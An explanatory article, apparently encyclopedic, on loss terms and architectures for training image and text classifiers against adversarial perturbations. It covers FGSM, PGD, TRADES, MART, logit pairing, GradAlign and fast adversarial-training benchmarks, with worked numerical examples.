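# Loss terms and network architectures for training models against adversarial perturbations

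## Adversarial perturbations and how models are trained against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model fail. The usual example is a photograph with a faint pattern added to it. The photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into classes) gives the wrong class, often with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet this way by changing pixel values by about the smallest amount that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Adversarial perturbations also exist for text, audio and video. To make a model resist them, a developer can change the loss (the quantity that training reduces) or the network itself.

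### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, which for images is normally measured by a norm.

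Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes them by +0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is the largest single change, 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.07. With ε = 0.05, an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 threat model permits this perturbation, but an ℓ1 threat model doesn't. If the attacker instead changes all three pixels by 0.05, only the ℓ∞ model permits it, because the ℓ2 norm is about 0.087 and the ℓ1 norm is 0.15.

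The gap between norms widens as images grow. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing every number by that much produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same images, less than a third of that distance. But the ℓ2 budget also lets an attacker change a single pixel value by the full 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, so neither set of permitted changes contains the other.

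### FGSM and PGD

To attack a classifier, one looks for the permitted change that raises its loss the most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, pretends that the loss is linear near the input. The gradient then gives the rise in loss per unit of change in each pixel, and under an ℓ∞ budget the best move is to push every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

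$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. Suppose the gradient at the three pixels is 2.0, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.03. FGSM moves the pixels to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.83, and the linear approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.03 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.078. The third pixel contributes only 0.003 of this, but moving it doesn't make the perturbation any larger under this norm. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an invisible perturbation can do so much damage because these small contributions, added up over thousands of pixels, change the output a lot. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid pixel range.

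For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network's loss is nonlinear in its input, so the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict how the loss changes a short distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

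Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it back. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each pixel's change to ±ε; under ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε.
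4. Repeat from the new point for a fixed number of steps.

In this example, PGD starts from the original image for simplicity, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02. The first pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the projection reduces to 0.53. If the second pixel's gradient changes sign after the first step, PGD's second step moves that pixel in the opposite direction. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes a single step of size ε.

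### Adversarial training and its inner maximum

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed δ that hurts the current model most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of examples, updates the weights on the perturbed batch, and starts again with the next one. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (pixel values running from 0 to 255), so each weight update needed about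 eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the exact inner maximum, so a small loss at an input doesn't prove that every allowed perturbation would also give a small loss. The loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is nearby. It can also stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss still rises in some direction. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) tries to prevent this by nudging the search away from such points. Danskin's theorem, which is used to justify updating the weights at the attacker's solution, assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for these networks.

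Mądry and colleagues have decent evidence that the approximation is good enough for training. For each of several images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The local maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concede that a much higher, isolated maximum could still exist, but claim that gradient-following attacks will rarely find it. The adversarial loss also fell steadily in their training runs, whether or not a theorem guarantees that it will.

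Measured accuracy still depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for a perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all with the same weights and the same budget. Each accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better search can only lower it. A weak search does more harm during training than during evaluation. When the team trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow family of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD.

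### Warping and recolouring

Norms are convenient but match human perception poorly. If a striped row of pixels with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 shifts by one pixel, every value changes by 0.8. This is an enormous perturbation in any norm, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. An ℓ∞ budget large enough to allow that shift would also allow noise that erases the picture.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that moves pixels and leaves their colours mostly unchanged. Each output pixel takes its value from a slightly displaced position in the original image, or from a blend of the four nearest pixels when that position falls between them. The attack searches for displacements that cause a misclassification, and it penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels to keep the warp smooth. When people saw a warped image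 next to its original and had to pick the more realistic one, they picked the warped image 47% of the time, where indistinguishable images would give 50%.

StAdv succeeded on 49% of attempts against a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD adversarial training, and FGSM succeeded on 23%. The comparison is not quite fair because FGSM had to stay within 8/255, while StAdv had only a smoothness penalty and no hard limit. Dai and colleagues later tested StAdv with a fixed bound on the warp, which makes it a bounded threat model like the others.

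*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack that changes an image's colours without moving its pixels. The attacker picks one function from colours to colours and applies it to the whole image, so two pixels of the same red both become the same new red. The attack limits how far any colour may move and pushes similar colours to move in similar ways. Because the change is uniform, it can be large before anyone notices. In standard RGB values, the attack allows changes of about 25/255 per channel, three times the usual ℓ∞ bound. Within this limit, it reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%.

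### Word substitution, and why text needs a different search

The most studied attack on text swaps words for near-synonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes a film review that complains of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. A sentiment classifier rates the review negative with 78% confidence. After the attack replaces "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", the classifier rates it positive.

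PGD cannot find such swaps directly because it relies on small changes. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.52, but a word cannot move slightly from "terrible" toward "horrific". Models turn each word into a vector and can compute a gradient with respect to it, but a small step along that gradient nearly always lands on a point that corresponds to no word. Attacks therefore search over combinations of substitutes. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes the common two-step pattern, in which an attack lists candidate substitutes for every word and then decides which substitute, if any, to use at each position. A twenty-word review with eight candidates per word has 9²⁰ possible versions, about 10¹⁹, which is too many to test exhaustively.

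Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 60 altered texts. For up to 20 rounds, it favours texts that raise the model's probability for the wrong class, splices pairs of them together and mutates the results. It fooled the sentiment model on 97% of reviews while changing at most a fifth of the words, and human readers still gave the original label 92.3% of the time. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a greedy method that needs less computation. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it. Then, starting with the most influential words, it tries synonyms that match the part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning close. On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about one word in six and querying the model 166 times on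 average.

Both attacks are black-box and need no gradient. With white-box access, the gradient can help choose which swaps to try first, and *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) uses it this way to guide a search.

Perturbation budgets are also defined differently for text. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) measures the size of a perturbation by the share of words replaced. Jin and colleagues instead require a minimum similarity between the original and perturbed sentences, so their ε is a lower limit on similarity, whereas an image budget is an upper limit on perturbation size.

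Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend the model by adding 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set and retraining from scratch, but they found no gain in robustness on the test set. This is weak evidence against adversarial training for text, because they generated the reviews only once, against the original model, while the min-max objective requires new perturbations against the current model at every step.

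### Where an attack enters the loss

A regularisation term is an extra quantity R that the trainer adds to the loss, with a weight λ, to discourage some unwanted property:

$$\text{total loss} = L + \lambda R$$

The value of weight decay, the familiar penalty on large weights, does not depend on any attack, whereas the value of an attack-specific loss term does. In logistic regression, the two can be close. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the correct class's score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training resembles a penalty on that sum. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it is gentler than weight decay because its effect fades once the classifier is confident and correct. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget instead, the penalty depends on the Euclidean length of the weight vector, so changing the threat model changes the penalty even when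 the model stays the same.

A deep network has no such formula, so computing the term requires running an attack. Suppose R measures how far the logits (the scores a classifier gives each class before they become probabilities) move when an attack perturbs the input, as in one of the terms that Dai and colleagues study. R can depend on the set of allowed changes, since an ℓ∞ ball and a family of smooth warps move the logits in different ways. It can also depend on the search method, since a single gradient step, ten steps and a draw of random noise will each produce a different distance for the same budget. If the model takes both a picture and a caption, R can also depend on whether the attack perturbs the picture, the caption or both.

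The architecture is chosen separately from the loss, and it determines which functions training can reach when minimizing that loss. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, although the same networks learned to classify unperturbed data well. Larger networks trained with the same attack reached lower adversarial loss. To isolate the effect of an architecture, researchers must hold the training method fixed while varying the network, as Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) did when comparing convolutional networks in *Robust Principles*.

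### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set, so an input on which even one attack succeeds counts as a failure. Here is an invented model on ten inputs:

| Input | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Warping attack | Both attacks survived |
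|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 2 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 5 | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 6 | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 7 | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 8 | correct | wrong | correct | no |
| 9 | correct | wrong | correct | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
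| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **70%** | **60%** | **40%** |

The model's union accuracy is 40%, well below its accuracy against either attack alone, because the two attacks mostly succeed on different inputs. If their successes had overlapped as much as possible, union accuracy would have been 60%. Readers cannot determine the overlap from the two separate accuracies.

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one attack per input. An attacker who can apply several attacks to the same image does more harm. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network against an ℓ∞ attack and measured 30.6% accuracy under that attack, 50.6% under recolouring and 16.0% under warping. Union accuracy over the three attacks is therefore at most 16.0%. With all three applied together to each image, accuracy was 2.2%.

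For single-norm budgets, many papers report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one that only queries the model. An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The result is therefore a union accuracy over search methods within one threat model. Because the set is fixed, a defence is less likely to be tested against a badly tuned attack. The gradient-free attack also helps expose gradient masking, where a defence looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Peng and colleagues run AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the much larger ImageNet, but neither setting tests warping or recolouring.

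## Choosing a loss term for one known attack

If a developer knows which attack a model will face, the obvious loss term measures how much damage that attack can do. A few lines of algebra give this damage exactly for a linear classifier, but every practical term for a deep network is an approximation. Published methods differ in what they approximate and how much computation they need.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

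A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes a score w·x + b and predicts the score's sign. Its margin on an input x is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the attacker chooses δ within the budget to make this change as negative as possible.

With an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can move every coordinate by ε, independently of the others. Moving coordinate i in the harmful direction costs the classifier ε|wᵢ| of margin, so the worst total is

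$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,(w \cdot \delta) = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

With an ℓ2 budget only the length of δ is limited. A vector of fixed length does the most harm when it points straight against yw, and the margin then falls by ε‖w‖₂. With an ℓ1 budget the attacker does best to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest weight. Two classifiers with different weights, attacked with ε = 0.1, lose these amounts of margin:

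| Weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 | 0.1 × √(9 + 16) = 0.5 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| (5, 0) | 0.1 × (5 + 0) = 0.5 | 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

If both classifiers have a margin of 0.6 on some input, the ℓ∞ attack fools the one with weights (3, −4) but not the other. The ℓ2 attack lowers both margins equally, and the ℓ1 attack lowers the margin of (5, 0) more. So a trainer who expects ℓ∞ attacks should penalise the ℓ1 norm of the weights. This penalty favours relying on few inputs, and it would be the wrong one against an ℓ1 attacker. The trainer doesn't have to run an attack, because replacing the margin m in the logistic loss by m − ε‖w‖₁ gives the adversarial training loss exactly.

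### From weights to input gradients

A deep network has no single weight vector, but very close to a given input its loss is roughly linear, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes over the role of w:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta$$

The same algebra gives a worst-case loss of about L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget and L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget. The second term in each is the input-gradient penalty. In the earlier three-pixel FGSM example, the ℓ∞ penalty is 0.078, the same as the rise in loss that FGSM predicts, and the ℓ2 penalty is about 0.062.

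To compute the penalty, the trainer runs the network forward and backward once to get the input gradient, takes its norm, and adds the result to the loss. Updating the weights then requires differentiating through this gradient, which is called double backpropagation. It takes noticeably more computation than an ordinary update but needs no search for a perturbation. A model with several inputs can have a separate penalty for each.

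The approximation holds only if the gradient is nearly constant across the allowed perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that the error grows roughly with the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and that the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where FGSM lands, are furthest from the original input. For example, if the loss depends on one pixel as 0.1 + 200δ², its gradient at δ = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero, yet changing the pixel by 0.05 raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.6. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making its loss flat exactly at the training inputs and steep a short distance away.

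Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, included an input-gradient penalty in a comparison on CIFAR-10. The resulting network classified 95.34% of clean images correctly and 0% under twenty-step PGD with ε = 0.031. I would not treat this as a fair test of the penalty at its best.

An undefended network of the same design scores 95.29% on clean images, so at the chosen strength the penalty seems to have barely changed the training. More generally, Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that methods that regularise the model instead of training on attacked inputs haven't produced higher robustness than standard adversarial training.

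### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues start from a simple piece of bookkeeping. An attack succeeds on an input either because the model already gets that input wrong, or because the model gets it right but the decision boundary lies within ε. Ordinary training on clean inputs reduces the plain mistakes. Their method, TRADES, adds a term that pushes the boundary away from the inputs:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

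Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model outputs, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), measures how far the distribution q is from p, and is zero when they are equal. Zhang and colleagues state the term for a general loss and write its coefficient as 1/λ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) gives the KL form used here.

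One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the class probabilities for the clean input.
2. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the input.
3. Run PGD from there, climbing the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031.
4. Add the clean cross-entropy to β times the divergence, and update the weights.

The noise in step 2 is necessary because the divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the clean input, so its gradient there is also zero. A first-order penalty on the divergence at that point would always be zero, however fragile the model.

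Take a two-class input whose correct class has probability 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it. The term is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

The clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. With β = 1 the total loss is about 0.33, and with β = 6 it is about 1.46, of which the divergence makes up 93%. The attack hasn't changed the predicted class, but the drop in confidence still raises the loss. Swapping the two distributions raises the divergence to 0.311. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the swapped order, so a coefficient tuned for one order may not suit the other.

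The correct label appears only in the cross-entropy. A trainer can therefore compute the divergence on unlabelled images too.

### What the coefficient trades away

Raising β buys robust accuracy with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks with a range of coefficients, on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) and on the handwritten digits of MNIST (ε = 0.1), and attacked them with PGD:

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
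|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by more than 5. The better value depends on how often attacks occur. If all errors are equally bad, β = 1 gives fewer errors than β = 0.1 when more than about 19% of inputs are under attack, and β = 5 gives fewer than β = 1 when more than about 47% are. For a developer who expects attacks to be rare, the larger coefficient makes sense only if an error under attack is much worse than an ordinary one. On MNIST the choice hardly matters, since clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

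Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a toy problem in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because a perturbation can move any point into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean and 50% robust accuracy. This proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs, because the perturbation in the toy problem changes the correct label, while a change of 0.031 per pixel very rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

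TRADES improves on plain adversarial training at some values of its coefficient β. On a larger network, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Raising β to 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered that robust accuracy only to 56.43%, so a longer search of the same kind finds few additional successful attacks. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which other entrants supplied the attacks.

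### MART and misclassified inputs

The divergence in TRADES compares the model's outputs with each other, so it can be small on an input that the model gets wrong. If the correct class has probability 0.2 before the attack and 0.1 after it, the term is only 0.044, a fifth of its value in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues suspected that such inputs deserve more attention, and tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network with PGD and picked out the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack, along with an equally large set that it classified correctly. Then they retrained the network, treating one set differently each time:

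- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed cut robustness sharply. Doing so with the correctly classified set cut it only slightly.
- Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference, but weakening the attack on the correctly classified set did some harm.
- Adding a KL term on the misclassified images raised robustness a lot, and adding it on the correctly classified set raised it less.

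Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), builds this into the loss:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The factor 1 − p_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to wrong classes on the clean input. It equals 0.1 in the example with clean probability 0.9, and 0.8 in the example with 0.2. After weighting, the divergences of 0.226 and 0.044 become 0.023 and 0.036, so the misclassified input now contributes more. Wang and colleagues use a probability because a rule that switched the term on only for mistakes would have no useful gradient.

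BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\big)$$

The second logarithm penalises a high probability on any single wrong class. If the correct class has probability 0.5, this term is about 0.51 when the most likely wrong class has probability 0.4, and about 0.11 when that probability is 0.1. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the ordinary cross-entropy, computes the outputs for the clean and attacked images, and combines them using the formula. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets the coefficient to 6.

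The retraining experiment is good evidence that these images matter, but weaker evidence about why. Images that a network misclassifies probably also have few similar images in the training set, and removing the attack from such images may hurt even if misclassification is not the cause.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an earlier and simpler term. In their version of adversarial training, the model learns to give a clean image and its attacked copy the same label, but nothing in the loss marks the copy as closer to that image than to any other image of the same class. Adversarial logit pairing adds this information by penalising the distance between the two sets of logits:

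$$J + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i) - f(x'_i) \big\|_2^2$$

J is the adversarial training loss on a batch of m clean images and their attacked copies, and f gives the logits. The trainer generates the copies with PGD, runs both versions through the network, and adds the average distance between their logits to J.

Logits can be far apart even when the predictions are identical. Logits of (2.2, 0) and (5.2, 3.0) give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, which is 2.2 in both cases. The KL divergence is therefore zero, but the pairing term is large. The pairing term thus restricts the network in ways that don't affect any classification.

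On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing raised accuracy under targeted white-box attacks (attacks that aim for a particular wrong class) from 3.9% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) later reduced such a network's accuracy to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logit distance has also been used for a different purpose, to prepare models for attacks that are absent from training.

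The four losses differ in where they apply the label and in what the attack tries to increase during training:

| Method | Images in the classification loss | Extra term | What PGD increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | attacked | none | classification loss |
| Logit pairing | clean and attacked | distance between logits | classification loss |
| TRADES | clean | KL divergence | the KL divergence |
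| MART | attacked | KL divergence, weighted by 1 − p_y(x) | classification loss |

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

All of these methods run PGD for every batch, which makes them slow. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single FGSM step, so each weight update needs only two gradient computations.

Despite this saving, training with FGSM can fail suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This is known as catastrophic overfitting. A developer who watches only the training loss would mistake it for a breakthrough, so the practical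 safeguard is to run a short PGD attack on held-out images at regular intervals.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the linear approximation. They measured gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After that, FGSM's single step no longer found harmful perturbations, so the network was training on harmless ones.

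They found the same collapse in a network with one layer and four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero brought alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find any such filter in deep networks, so the mechanism there is less certain.

An earlier remedy, from Wong, Rice and Kolter, starts FGSM at a random point within the budget. They thought this helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, which removes the variety, and robust accuracy stayed about the same (50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training). They suggest that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. Consistent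 with this, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with a random start. Both remedies still fail at larger ε. With a random start, training worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% at 10/255.

Stopping training just before the collapse also helps, but at ε = 16/255 a random-start network stopped this way reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

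GradAlign, the term that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, penalises misalignment directly:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\,\big]$$

where η is a random perturbation drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball. The trainer computes the gradient at the image and at one random neighbour, takes the cosine, and adds the result to the FGSM training loss. Unlike the input-gradient penalty, Ω ignores the size of the gradient. A perfectly linear classifier with enormous weights has Ω = 0 and very little robustness. GradAlign doesn't make the model robust by itself. It keeps the loss straight enough for FGSM to find the perturbations that do.

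With this term, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255. Below about 6/255 the term helped little, because the simpler methods worked almost as well. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at the usual budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, so they did not need the term. The term requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) argues that methods of this kind can take as long as the multi-step training they were meant to replace.

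### Fast methods under equal conditions

Papers on fast training use different networks, schedules and amounts of data, so their reported accuracies are hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. For each dataset, they used every method to train the same network for 100 epochs, without extra data, and with three random seeds. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with a hundred classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

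The right multi-step baseline is PGD training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights, because the fast methods use averaging as well. Some of the results under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s | 28,573 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s | 11,463 s |
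| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 s | 11,200 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 s | 15,309 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s | 35,944 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s | 8,129 s |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s | 8,109 s |

LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse. It comes within about half a point of the multi-step baseline on every dataset and takes less than half the time. FGSM-PGI, which starts each perturbation from gradients saved earlier in training, does nearly as well. Pan and Yao say that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Many of them do match or surpass PGD without averaging, which scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10. When PGD uses averaging, "match" is more accurate than "surpass", because LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is about as small as the variation between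 seeds.

GradAlign does worse than its original results suggest. It prevents the collapse, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer to train than PGD and was less robust. Plain FGSM's robust accuracy doesn't fall to 0% here, presumably because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which works as early stopping.

Results on one dataset can be a poor guide to choosing a loss term. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions around an input, was the best of the single-step methods on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell 12 points behind LIET, and its clean accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 14 points. NuAT is an exception to Pan and Yao's description of the rankings as broadly stable across datasets.

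An average can also hide a run that collapsed. ELLE, a term that encourages local linearity and takes less compute, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce roughly these figures. It is therefore worth running a single-step method several times and checking each run.

### A recent loss with a second network

Newer losses for multi-step training often add a second network to guide the one being trained. *D2R* (2025) pairs a guidance model with a target model. It adjusts the target model's output distribution using one loss function on attacked images and a different one on clean images. It also combines gradients from both models to create the attacked images, whereas TRADES uses only the model being trained.

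*D2R* is meant to correct two weaknesses of earlier methods of this kind. Their loss functions give the target model too little guidance, and their two networks don't work together when creating attacked images. The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with two target networks, and the paper describes the trained models as highly robust.

Training with a second network takes more compute, and a much simpler change, weight averaging, can help a good deal. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, weight averaging alone raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% with the same attack and almost no extra training time, though clean accuracy fell by 3 points. A one-point difference between two losses could easily come from a training detail like this.

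The design of these terms is also still changing. In *RegMix*, Liu and Ojha (2025) argue that mean squared error, commonly used to pull two output distributions together, treats the differences between them too uniformly. In a two-class problem, squared error is the same when a probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 as when it falls from 0.11 to 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.037 for the first fall and 0.169 for the second. Liu and Ojha replace squared error with a weighted form of mutual learning, in which networks train on each other's outputs, and add a clean target distribution to the adversarial objective.

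## Whether a loss term protects against attacks it was not trained on

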